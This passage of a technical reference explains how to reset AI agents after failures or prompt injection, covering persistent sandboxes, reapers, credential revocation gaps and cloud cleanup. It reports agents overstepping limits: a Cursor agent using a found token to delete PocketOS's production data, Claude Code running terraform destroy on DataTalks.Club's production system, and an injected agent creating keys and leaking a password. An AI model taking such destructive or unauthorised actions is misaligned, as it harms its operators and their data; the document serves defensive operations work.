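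Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, ties the sandbox more closely to the session. Anthropic's *Session operations* states that deleting a session permanently removes its record, events and sandbox, including the files the session produced. Memory stores, credential vaults, uploaded files and environment definitions are separate resources and remain. If the agent saved the customer's instruction to a memory store, a new session with access to that store could read it. Deleting the session also deletes the events that record what the agent did, so an operator investigating a problem should export them first or archive the session instead, which preserves its history.

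In Claude Managed Agents, an environment definition lists the packages each new sandbox should have. hi120ki notes in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that sessions sharing an environment also share a cache of these packages. The operator chooses the packages, so the cache is a smaller concern than a disk the agent can write to, but a bad package on the list would return in every new session.

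### Disks and snapshots that restore the old state

Until March 2026, AgentCore agents lost their files whenever a session stopped. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a directory that persists after a session stops, so an agent can resume without reinstalling its software. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry service also restores an agent's state automatically after idle periods and restarts. This is useful in ordinary work, but stopping a machine no longer wipes it.

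An example in AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* stores the agent's conversation history on the surviving disk, next to its project files, so the agent still has the earlier conversation after it is stopped and resumed. If the ticket company had followed this example, the agent would have reloaded the customer's instruction in a new microVM without reading the order again.

A new session ID gets an empty directory. The old session's directory remains until nobody has called that session for 14 days or the operator updates the agent's version. If the session is called again after that, it starts with a clean directory. Neither event affects file systems that the customer attached. Every session can have access to these, and several agents can use them at once, so a script left there could reach agents that had no part in the original problem.

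On Kubernetes, deleting an agent's sandbox can erase the agent's files or keep them, depending on how the disk was created. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* describes both arrangements. If an administrator creates the disk separately and the sandbox refers to it by name, deleting the sandbox only detaches the disk, and a new sandbox with the same settings gets the files back. If the sandbox's own settings create the disk, deleting the sandbox also deletes the disk. The engineer has to check which arrangement applies, and delete any separate disk and its snapshots individually.

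A memory snapshot can restore running programs as well as files. Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, can save the full state of a running sandbox and resume it later. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, open network connections close on restoration, but programs that were listening for connections keep listening. An orphan process that was running at the time of the snapshot would therefore return. Old environment variables also return in the programs' memory, and they may include an old token.

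GKE can restore a snapshot automatically. It computes a fingerprint of a new sandbox's main settings and restores a snapshot if one exists with the same fingerprint and compatible hardware and software. In a cluster with snapshots enabled, an engineer could delete a sandbox, create a supposedly fresh one from the same settings, and get the old processes back. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots* also describes starting several sandboxes from one snapshot, which would copy any leftover process into each of them.

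Snapshots can outlast the sandbox by weeks. Modal, another sandbox provider, keeps file snapshots for 30 days and memory snapshots for seven by default, according to Modal's *Snapshots*. A snapshot from before the first bad action may be the best clean state to restart from, so the operator should compare each snapshot's date with the time of that action and delete only the later ones, after saving any evidence.

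### Sandboxes that stay up when nobody is using them

Closing a browser tab doesn't stop a hosted agent. OpenAI's guide says that closing the event stream an application uses to follow the agent's progress does not cancel the task. The user may think the run is over while the agent continues to use its tools.

A controller program can shut the sandbox down when it receives an "idle" signal, but the signal may come too early. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* explains the problem for self-hosted sandboxes, where OpenAI runs the agent's loop and the customer supplies the machine. Suppose a user sends a message while the machine is off. OpenAI requests a connection, and the controller starts the machine. Once the machine connects, the request clears and the session may briefly report that it is idle, because the agent has not yet begun the new task. A controller that acts on this signal shuts down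 the machine just as the work starts.

OpenAI recommends a grace period before shutdown. The controller should cancel the shutdown if new work arrives, and check the session's state again before stopping the machine. If the customer can't coordinate these steps, OpenAI advises leaving the machine running, which costs money. New work can also undo the teardown during a reset, because a late message can make the controller start a new machine. The operator should therefore block new input first, then wait for or cancel any startup already in progress.

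In Claude Managed Agents, a session can be idle while a longer workflow is still open, and interrupting the session does not end the workflow. Anthropic advises asking the agent to stop its workflows or waiting for them to end. Asking is unreliable when the operator is resetting the agent because it has stopped behaving as intended. Deleting the session while a workflow is open may succeed or return an error.

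Failed sessions can leave machines behind too. With self-hosted sandboxes, deleting an OpenAI session neither stops the machine nor sends a notice that could trigger a clean-up. When a session fails, the customer's controller has to check that the session is still in the failed state and then release the machine. Among the companies that rent out these machines, E2B sets a 30-minute timeout that restarts at every reconnection. Blaxel's *OpenAI Agents API* calls a machine's expiry time "a backstop, not confirmation of cleanup", and Runloop tells customers to check for orphaned machines after any interrupted run.

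### A stop request that did not stop the container

AWS's *Stop a running session* states that its stop operation "instantly terminates the specified session". *Runaway Agent Issue*, one user's report on GitHub, describes a session that the operation did not instantly terminate. The user was running Claude Code on AgentCore with a script that ran whenever the agent finished a turn. The script failed, and its error message went back to the agent as a new prompt, so every turn led to another. The loop lasted about 58 minutes and cost $72.67.

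The user sent a stop request, and AWS replied that the session did not exist or had already ended, but the container was still running and calling the model. Deploying a new version didn't help, because AgentCore waited for the agent to become idle before replacing it. The shutdown process also tried to back up the persistent disk before killing the container, but the agent kept writing to the disk and the backup never finished.

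The user ended the loop by denying the agent's AWS identity permission to call any model. This took effect within about a minute and blocked the agent's next action without needing to reach the container. It would have broken every other session using that identity, so the user recommends giving each deployed agent its own identity.

This is a single account with no explanation from AWS, so it is unclear how common the fault is or whether AWS has fixed it. But AWS's sample code would make the fault easy to miss. When a stop request gets the reply this user received, the sample prints that the session is "not found or already terminated" and does nothing more. AWS advises customers to keep their own list of active sessions, yet its sample adds a session only after a call succeeds, so a session whose first call times out may be running and missing from the list. An operator can check whether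 a stop worked by looking for new model calls in the usage logs.

### A reaper for abandoned runs

A *reaper* is a timed job that finds and destroys abandoned sandboxes. TanStack, a publisher of open-source JavaScript libraries, supplies one for agents that keep working after their user disconnects. TanStack's *Reaping & Retention (Advanced)* stresses that this reaper is a function the developer must schedule. If the developer forgets, abandoned sandboxes keep running and no warning appears.

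On each sweep, the reaper lists all runs whose users have left and handles up to 25 of them, one at a time. It first checks whether a run has passed its time limit. If not, it reads the end of a journal file inside the sandbox, where a final line shows that the agent has exited. TanStack's earlier, longer version of the guide gives eight possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | The sandbox afterwards |
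|---|---|---|
| `producing` | The agent is still working | Still running |
| `finalized` | The agent had finished, and the reaper saved its transcript | Destroyed |
| `expired` | The run passed its time limit, and the reaper cancelled it | Destroyed |
| `budget-exceeded` | The agent had finished, but closing its records took longer than allowed | Destroyed |
| `unknown` | The reaper could not tell whether the agent had finished | Left alone for now |
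| `not-claimed` | Another server has the run, often because the user came back | Left to that server |
| `failed` | An error interrupted the reaper's work on this run | Uncertain |
| `reclaim-failed` | The run ended and its transcript is safe, but destroying the sandbox failed | Possibly still running |

`reclaim-failed` is the outcome that most urgently needs a person's attention. The reaper has already recorded the run as ended, so the run drops off its list and no later sweep retries the destruction. The older guide's sample code for scheduled sweeps warned only about `failed` and `unknown` runs, and the guide supplied a separate alert function for `reclaim-failed`. The current sample warns about all three.

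The same problem explains why the reaper reads a journal. TanStack's reconnection function always records a run as ended when it returns, even if the agent was in the middle of a task. A simpler reaper that reconnected to each run for a few seconds to check whether it had ended would therefore drop unfinished runs from the list and leave their sandboxes running.

Even `expired` and `finalized` do not guarantee that the sandbox is gone. If the run's record lacks the sandbox's key, or the key belongs to a different provider, TanStack's clean-up code writes a log entry but reports no error. The reaper cannot list sandboxes directly, so it misses any sandbox whose run record was deleted before a sweep. TanStack recommends setting an idle timeout with the provider as a backup. An operator can also compare the reaper's results with the provider's list of running machines.

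The time limit should depend on how long the agent's work takes. TanStack suggests an hour for an agent whose tasks can run for 20 minutes, since a shorter limit might cancel real work. The interval between sweeps adds to the delay. With a 30-minute limit and a sweep every 30 minutes, an abandoned agent could run for almost an hour after its user left. Sweeping every minute nearly removes the extra delay and requires only one quick database query each time.

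A reaper keeps any sandbox that might contain unfinished work. An operator who is resetting an agent because of a prompt injection should therefore destroy the agent's sandbox directly and use the reaper only to remove forgotten ones.

### What teardown cannot reach

Teardown has no effect on anything the agent made over the network. The ticket company's webhook, the sent email and the rented server would remain. Finding cloud resources such as the server requires separate methods. The new API key would also keep working, because deleting the file that holds a key does not revoke it. If the agent had sent the colleague's password to the outside address, anyone there who could reach the database could use the password.

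An operator can reduce what is left over by limiting the sandbox's network access before the run. OpenAI allows all outbound connections by default, but an operator can block them all or list up to 100 permitted host names. With no network, the agent could not have rented a server or registered a webhook from inside the sandbox. It also could not have fetched sales data, so the engineer would have had to export the figures and supply them as a file.

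A list of permitted hosts is less restrictive but takes work to maintain. OpenAI requires exact names, with separate entries for subdomains and for any address a site redirects to, so ordinary tasks can fail until someone adds the missing entry. Some tool servers that OpenAI runs inside the sandbox don't work with a restricted network. Anthropic offers a similar limited mode with an option to allow access to package registries and code hosts. That option lets an agent install software, but an agent with an account on a code host could also leave something there.

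If the ticket company had let the sandbox connect only to the payment firm, the agent could not have rented the server from the sandbox. It could still have created the API key and the webhook, because both are at the payment firm. With that restriction, the engineer would have had only one outside company to check.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents the agent from copying them. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read the sandbox's environment variables, and recommends storing secrets in a vault outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how the hosting company Vercel does this with a firewall that adds the credential to each request as it leaves the sandbox. The agent can then use a payment token, for example, without seeing it. The operator has to configure this for each service, and it doesn't suit programs that need the secret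 itself, for example to sign a document locally.

Some credentials may have to stay inside the sandbox. For example, a self-hosted sandbox needs a key to connect to OpenAI, and the agent's code can read that key. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* therefore calls for a separate key that can only connect environments, while the application's more powerful key stays outside. If the connection key were stolen, it would still be worth revoking, but it could not be used to start new sessions or run a model.

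Neither measure prevents the agent from obtaining a new credential through a permitted connection. If the agent requests an API key from the payment firm, the firewall adds the token to the request and the firm sends the new key back into the sandbox, where the agent can read and copy it. The engineer can prevent this by using a payment token without permission to create keys. The agent then can't set up the nightly job on its own, because a person has to create the job's key.

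## Revoking an agent's credentials: one token followed from issue to expiry

A credential works from any computer that has a copy of it, so destroying the agent's sandbox does not end the agent's access. The engineer has to revoke each credential with the company that issued it, and even then some services may accept it for minutes or hours longer.

Suppose the payment firm issued the ticket company's token through OAuth, a widely used standard for letting software act on an account without giving it the account's password.

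### Issue, renewal and revocation

The engineer signs in to the payment firm's website and approves the agent's access. The firm's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, records the approval as a *grant* and sends the agent's software two strings. The *access token* goes with every request for sales data and expires after 60 minutes. The *refresh token* goes only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. A refresh token often lasts weeks or months, so the agent can keep working long after the first access token has expired.

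*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how software ends this access early. The software sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that software and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

The engineer should revoke the refresh token first. A server that can revoke access tokens should then cancel every access token issued under the same grant. If the engineer revokes only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and any leftover process that holds it can get a new access token.

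A success reply doesn't prove that the server revoked the token, because the server sends the same reply when it doesn't recognise the string. An engineer who pastes half a token, for example, gets a success. Many services list the applications a user has approved, so the engineer can check that the agent's grant is gone from that list. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the software must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

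### Why a revoked token can still work

Many access tokens are signed documents. Each one lists the account it is for, what its holder may do and when it expires, and carries a digital signature that only the authorization server can produce. The payment firm's sales-data service checks the signature with a public key it already has, then compares the expiry time with its own clock. It doesn't need to contact the authorization server, so requests stay fast and the service keeps working when that server is down.

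Revoking the token changes a record on the authorization server. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time still accepts it, because the signature is correct and the token has not expired. If the engineer revokes the token at minute 10, this service continues to accept it until it expires at minute 60.

The payment firm can shorten this gap by issuing access tokens that are random strings with no content. The service then has to check the token with the authorization server at every request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. This adds traffic, and the service can't work when the authorization server is down. Some services reduce the load by reusing each answer for a few minutes, but a revoked token can then keep working for that long. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that a revocation may also reach some servers later than others.

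The authorization server can instead push revocations to the services. No standard for this existed in 2013, but South describes one that the OpenID Foundation has since developed, the Shared Signals Framework, which sends notices of revocations and other security events in near-real time. A service can keep checking signatures itself and use these notices to maintain a short list of revoked tokens to refuse. The gap between revocation and refusal shrinks to the delivery time, provided the notice arrives and the service acts on it.

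### Amazon's cut-off by issue time

Programs on AWS usually get access by assuming a *role*, a named set of permissions. They receive temporary credentials that last one hour by default and 12 hours at most, according to AWS. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke these credentials after AWS issues them. But AWS checks the role's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make the credentials useless by changing what the role allows.

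AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds a rule to the role. The rule denies every action to any session that began before a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds after the click, because the rule takes time to spread and a session might begin somewhere that does not have it yet. Sessions that begin after the cut-off work normally, so staff can sign in again and continue.

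Anything the agent left running can also sign in again. If the ticket company's rented server could still assume the role, it would get a new session after half a minute and go on processing batches. The engineer has to remove the server's permission to assume the role before denying the old sessions. The rule also has no effect on permanent access keys, because requests signed with them carry no issue time for AWS to compare.

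Everyone else who uses the role loses their current session and possibly unsaved work. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to deny a single session instead, which is better when an agent shares a role with people or other programs.

An administrator who writes a rule denying a named user, without a cut-off time, has to leave it in place until the user's credentials expire, because the rule blocks the credentials but doesn't invalidate them. AWS's *Revoke user access* advises keeping the rule for at least 12 hours, because an active session regains its access if the administrator removes it sooner.

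### Calculating the remaining exposure

The *remaining exposure* is the longest time after a reset for which any of the agent's credentials could still work. It covers every copy of each credential and every *derived credential*, which is a token or key that someone obtained by using another credential. Let *t* be the time of the reset and *C* the set of all these credentials. For each credential *c*, *E(c)* is the time when it expires, and *V(c)* is the time when its revocation has taken effect at every service that accepts it. The remaining exposure *R* is then:

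*R* = the maximum, over all *c* in *C*, of [ min( *E(c)*, *V(c)* ) − *t* ]

The formula takes the minimum because a credential stops working at its expiry or its effective revocation, whichever comes first, and the maximum because access remains until the last credential stops working. If a credential never expires and nobody revokes it, both times are infinite and so is *R*. A credential that stopped working before the reset counts as zero. Copies of one token expire at the same time but need separate entries if they are used at services that receive the revocation at different times.

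Suppose the authorization server issues a 60-minute access token at minute 0, and the engineer resets the agent and revokes both tokens at minute 10.

| Situation | When access ends | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The service asks the authorization server at every request | Minute 10 | Close to zero |
| The service reuses each answer for up to 5 minutes | Minute 15 at the latest | Up to 5 minutes |
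| The service checks only the signature and the expiry time | Minute 60 | 50 minutes |
| The service checks only the signature and the expiry time, and the agent's software renewed its token at minute 9 | Minute 69 | 59 minutes |
| The agent also created a permanent key, and the engineer revokes it three days after the reset | Three days after the reset | 72 hours |
| The agent also created a permanent key, and nobody revokes it | Never | Unlimited |

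The renewal at minute 9 matters because each renewal starts a new lifetime. If access tokens last *L* minutes and the refresh token stops working *d* minutes after the reset, the last access token can remain valid for up to *d* + *L* minutes after the reset. With a 60-minute token and a 15-minute delay, that is 75 minutes. A five-minute token reduces the total to 20 minutes, 15 of which come from the engineer's delay.

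The token's lifetime doesn't affect the total, because the permanent key still works after the token is revoked. The set *C* can also grow after the reset. A leftover process with a working token could create another key at minute 59, so the engineer should list the account's keys immediately after the reset and again after the token expires.

Derived credentials can outlive the permission behind them even when nobody has created a permanent key. In *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the S3 access grant*, a question on the AWS re:Post support forum, a user deleted a grant for a storage folder but could still read the files until the credentials' one-hour lifetime ended. Another user explained that deleting the grant stops AWS from issuing new credentials under it but doesn't invalidate existing ones. A credential can also depend on several sources of authority at once, and the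 protocol near the end of this reference handles that case.

### Credentials the agent created or found

Found credentials are the hardest to trace, and because they belong to other people, revoking everything in the agent's name leaves them working.

PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost a production database after an AI agent used a credential it had found. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. According to the founder's first-hand account (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

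The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses through Railway's command-line tool, without realising that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume and the backups kept with it. PocketOS restored its service from a three-month-old copy.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent used a long-lived Railway token stored on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway later recovered the data, which Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

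Secondary accounts differ on which key the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that it was an AWS key and that the agent then searched for the backups. Crane and Abdelwahab both print the request, which went to Railway with a Railway token, and both attribute the loss of the backups to the deletion of the volume. They were on opposite sides of a dispute, so their agreement is strong evidence. An engineer who relied on Smith's version would have replaced an AWS key and left the Railway token active.

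Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Those tokens limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab mentions control over individual permissions only for third-party applications that connect through OAuth. A project token for managing production web addresses could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

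Revoking the token could not have helped once the agent had found it, because the deletion took nine seconds. A token restricted to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. Railway now holds every deletion made through its API for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its website.

Found credentials are a common risk because many old ones still work. GitGuardian, a vendor that sells tools for finding exposed secrets, retested secrets that were valid when it found them in 2022. In January 2026, 64 percent of them still worked. GitGuardian puts the share at 66 percent for secrets found in 2023, 70 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025. If the yearly groups are comparable, owners who don't replace an exposed secret within about a year seldom do so later. The same research found that 60.4 percent of identities held long-lived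 secrets.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in these figures, and they cover secrets exposed in public code, so they don't show how long the keys that agents create stay valid. The company says teams leave old secrets in place because replacing one can break a program that depends on it, which is a plausible explanation for both exposed secrets and agents' keys.

After a routine reset, the engineer can limit the search to credentials that the agent used, according to the logs of the services that accept them. After a prompt injection, it is safer to replace every credential the agent could read, since the agent may have sent out a password without using it. Replacing them all takes more work and breaks some programs. A later section describes breaches at Cloudflare in 2023 and the Trivy project in 2026, in which stolen credentials still worked because not all of them had been replaced.

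### Ending a permission when its subtask ends

Crane's token still worked long after anyone needed it for web addresses. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies the same problem within a single coding task, where an agent needs a file for one step but keeps access to it for the whole run. Santos-Grueiro proposes PORTICO, a program that checks every tool request before it runs.

In one example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks a contract that a person wrote before the run and issues a *handle*, a temporary reference that permits specific actions on that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of available actions. Only events from trusted software or people can end or extend a permission.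 If the agent writes that it has finished the subtask, PORTICO records the text but doesn't act on it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the second file again after the subtask had closed, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the version without revocation allowed all ten. In six further cases, a model received an instruction to reuse an old handle to change files, alter version-control data or contact an outside host. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while all six took effect under the version without revocation.

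The comparator lacked only PORTICO's withdrawal feature, so it was bound to allow reuse. The results therefore confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't show how often agents reuse old permissions without prompting.

Withdrawing permissions can also keep agents from finishing their work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. In other trials on real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while agents that kept their permissions succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes that gap to contracts that closed a permission too early or offered no way to reopen it, and to agents that didn't request a new one. Writing good contracts also takes time, which the study did not measure.

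PORTICO, like the SoundGate fence described earlier, protects only the actions that pass through it, so it would not check the ticket company's nightly job either.

### What a revocation receipt leaves open

A company with many services may enforce revocation through *gateways*, programs that allow or block each request to its tools. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the agent's permissions to save time. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path of a revocation through such a system into six stages.

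| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The notice is in the queue for sending |
| C2 | A receiving system has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent's requests |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

Many systems report success at one of the first four stages, and Liu and colleagues show why this is unsafe. Two cases can have identical records up to C3 even though every gateway receives the change in the first, while in the second one gateway does not and lets a forbidden request through. A program that reads only those records has to give the same answer in both cases, so if it reports completion, it is wrong in the second.

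The researchers then produced the second case on 16 rented servers. An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice. They sent 225 test calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. The four connected gateways refused all 113 of their calls, while the other four allowed all 112 of theirs, and every allowed call took effect.

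The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of servers. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call. The share was almost half because the researchers had cut off half the gateways. As Liu and colleagues say, it does not estimate how often revocation fails in real companies.

The researchers also tested a live agent, running OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini on ten file and database tasks and revoking its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the notice stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, causing 145 changes. The agent rarely completed its tasks in either condition, so the test provides little evidence about productive work, but it does show that an agent can keep making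 changes after the receivers have confirmed the revocation.

The researchers propose a monitor that reports completion only at C5. It correctly judged all eight test cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that accepted storage by the receivers as completion wrongly passed the other seven, and a rule that accepted confirmation from every gateway as completion wrongly passed five. The researchers designed these cases themselves. The monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator has listed, so it cannot detect a gateway missing from the inventory.

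The ticket company can't see the payment firm's gateways, but it can apply the same idea. Its engineer can search the firm's request log for calls the firm accepted under the old token after the reset. Any such call proves that revocation was incomplete at that time. Even if there are none, the engineer has to wait until the token expires, because a leftover process may not have used it yet.

### Removing the agent's identity everywhere

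If the agent has an identity of its own and the operator will not use it again, the operator can deprovision it. South sets out the steps for a company:

1. An administrator deletes the agent's record in the central identity provider, the system that manages the company's accounts. This also invalidates the credentials tied to that record.
2. The identity provider sends a removal notice to every connected organisation, for example through the Shared Signals Framework.
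3. Each service deletes the agent's identifier from its lists of who may do what.
4. The company transfers or shuts down any resources that the agent owns.

For consumer products, the process starts when a user deletes an agent or withdraws its permissions.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that an organisation may acknowledge the notice in the second step while one of its services never carries out the third. The company therefore needs confirmation from each service that the entry is gone. Deprovisioning also misses credentials in other people's names, such as the token the PocketOS agent used.

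South considers revocation largely unsolved for some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits. Anyone holding one of these tokens can make a more restricted copy for another agent without contacting the issuer. This is convenient when agents delegate work to one another, but the issuer has no list of the copies and no quick way to cancel them all.

### The limits of short lifetimes

GitGuardian recommends credentials that expire as soon as their task ends. These expire even if nobody knows they exist, so a gap in the inventory does less harm. A token that lasted an hour would probably have expired by the time the PocketOS agent found it, but short lifetimes don't replace revocation.

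An agent with a five-minute access token and a three-month refresh token can have access for three months, because it can use the refresh token to get new access tokens. A process left over after the reset can do the same just as easily, so in practice the operator has to protect and revoke the refresh token.

Some tasks also need access for longer than a token can safely last. South's example is an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several weeks. Nobody is there to sign in each time a token expires, so the agent needs a lasting identity of its own, which is valuable to an attacker. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, to limit the damage when revocation is slow. This works well against an agent that sends hundreds of emails, but it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which did its damage with one request.

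Expiry also doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted. Suppose the ticket company's agent asks the payment firm at minute 9 to send an export of customer records overnight. The firm checks the token when it receives the request, puts the job in a queue and runs it hours after the token has expired.

The payment firm could prevent this by checking the agent's authority again just before the job runs. Santos-Grueiro requires the same check for PORTICO in systems that handle several requests at once. If a permission ends while a permitted call is waiting, the system has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect, or the withdrawal stops only new requests. Few customers can find out whether an outside company does this, so the engineer should look for pending jobs in the payment firm's account and cancel each one.

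## Finding and deleting cloud resources: session tags, state files and a wrong deletion

After the ticket company's engineer has revoked all the agent's credentials, the rented server keeps running, and the company pays for it until someone deletes it. The engineer has to find the server and tell it apart from those that colleagues set up. The operator can prepare for this by labeling everything the agent creates, making the agent use a tool that records what it creates, or giving the agent its own cloud account.

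### Labels, state files and dedicated accounts

A *tag* is a label, made up of a name and a value, that a customer attaches to a cloud resource. Tagging everything an agent creates with the session's identifier lets the customer look for all of it with one search, but that search can miss resources. Some resources can't carry tags, and AWS's tables list some types as unsupported by Tag Editor, its page for searching and editing tags. According to AWS's *GetResources*, the search command covers one region (a geographical group of data centres) at a time and returns only resources that have or once had a tag.

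Tags can also be missing from resources that other resources create. For example, an Auto Scaling group starts and stops servers as demand changes. AWS's *Implementing and enforcing tagging* explains that a launch template, which holds the settings for new servers, can specify their tags. If the agent tags the group but leaves the tag out of the template, a search by tag may find the group and miss its servers.

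Terraform, a widely used tool that creates cloud resources from a written description, records each resource it creates in a *state file*. The command `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the file. The file includes resources that can't carry tags, but it omits anything the agent created without Terraform, such as a server started with a direct command, and any servers that a scaling group started later. If staff and the agent share one Terraform project, the file lists the resources of both without showing who requested them.

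With a dedicated account, or a dedicated project on Google Cloud, the operator doesn't need a list of the agent's resources. Everything inside belongs to the agent's work, so the operator can delete the whole account, including untagged resources in forgotten regions. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) recommends one account per agent workload partly because the company can then forbid large servers there without affecting anyone else. Deleting the account does not remove what the agent created elsewhere, such as the webhook at the payment firm. A dedicated account also suits new projects better than work on existing systems, because an agent that has to change the company's production database needs access to the account that holds it.

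### Deleting by session tag

The open-source tool tryaudex combines tags with short-lived credentials. It can tag AWS resources with the identifier of the session in which an agent created them, and delete them after the session. The deletion code is in *cleanup.rs* (version 0.1.6).

The user names a session, and the program searches AWS for resources with that session's tag. It searches only the user's default region unless the user has listed others. If the ticket company's default region is Ireland and the agent rented its server in Ohio, the search finds nothing, the same result as if no resources were left. The user can preview the deletions with a rough minimum daily cost for each item, such as 25 cents for a server or 41 cents for a database. These figures assume the smallest common sizes, so the real cost may be many times higher.

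The program then tries to delete each resource and reports it as deleted, failed or unsupported. It can delete resources such as servers, disks, storage buckets, queues and databases, but has no command for load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. It works only with AWS and returns an error for sessions on Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure.

"Deleted" means that AWS accepted the request. An encryption key first enters a seven-day waiting period, and AWS keeps a deleted secret recoverable for 30 days. Before deleting a database, the program has AWS save a final snapshot. This is a sensible precaution against deleting the wrong database, but the snapshot is a new copy of the old data, so the engineer has to add it to the inventory.

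The program deletes resources with the user's own AWS credentials, because the session's credentials have expired by the time anyone requests a cleanup. Any operator who revokes an agent's access before deleting its resources will have the same problem, since the agent can no longer delete them itself. Extending the agent's access for the cleanup would also extend it for any leftover process. Cleanup therefore needs separate credentials, with permission to search every region and delete every type of resource that the agent could create.

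A cleanup identity is dangerous if someone gives it the wrong target, and a user's everyday credentials may also be able to delete production systems. AWS can restrict many delete permissions to resources with a particular tag. A cleanup identity with this restriction could not delete an untagged production database. For this to work safely, the agent must not have permission to tag existing resources, because the cleanup would treat anything the agent had tagged as belonging to the agent.

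tryaudex can also report ended sessions that still have live resources, with the most expensive first. If the search for one session fails, the program skips that session without a warning. A session missing from the report may therefore be clean or may never have been searched, and the operator should count it as "unknown" until a direct search succeeds. Nor does the code show how many of an agent's resources get the tag in practice.

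### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform on AWS held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In February 2026 an agent that was supposed to delete some duplicate resources deleted the platform instead. Grigorev described the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

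Grigorev wanted to put a second website on AWS. Claude Code advised a separate Terraform setup, but Grigorev added the site to the platform's existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The two accounts together give this sequence:

1. At about 10 pm on 26 February, Grigorev began the work on a new computer. The platform's state file was still on the old one.
2. Claude Code, running with its permission checks off, ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without the state file, Terraform treated the platform as nonexistent and started to create about a hundred resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. Grigorev stopped it partway.
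3. Grigorev told the agent to identify the new duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those, without touching production.
4. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent said that it couldn't finish the deletions that way and would use `terraform destroy`, which it called cleaner and simpler. Grigorev let it run. At about 11 pm the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system.

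The deletion happened because the agent restored the old state file when it unpacked the folder. Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates. Before the agent unpacked the folder, the state file listed only what Terraform had just created, so `terraform destroy` would have deleted the duplicates as intended. Afterwards, the file listed the production system and none of the duplicates, so the command would have left behind any duplicates that the agent had not yet deleted.

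`terraform plan -destroy` lists what a destroy command would delete, without deleting anything. That list would have included the production database. In the interview, Grigorev recalled asking to see a list before the earlier deletions, but the state file changed after that request, so even a correct list would have been out of date.

Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database, much as Railway did in the PocketOS case. Around midnight Grigorev bought a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to the AWS bill. Support staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Without that snapshot, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost. Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network with Terraform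 and brought the platform back online.

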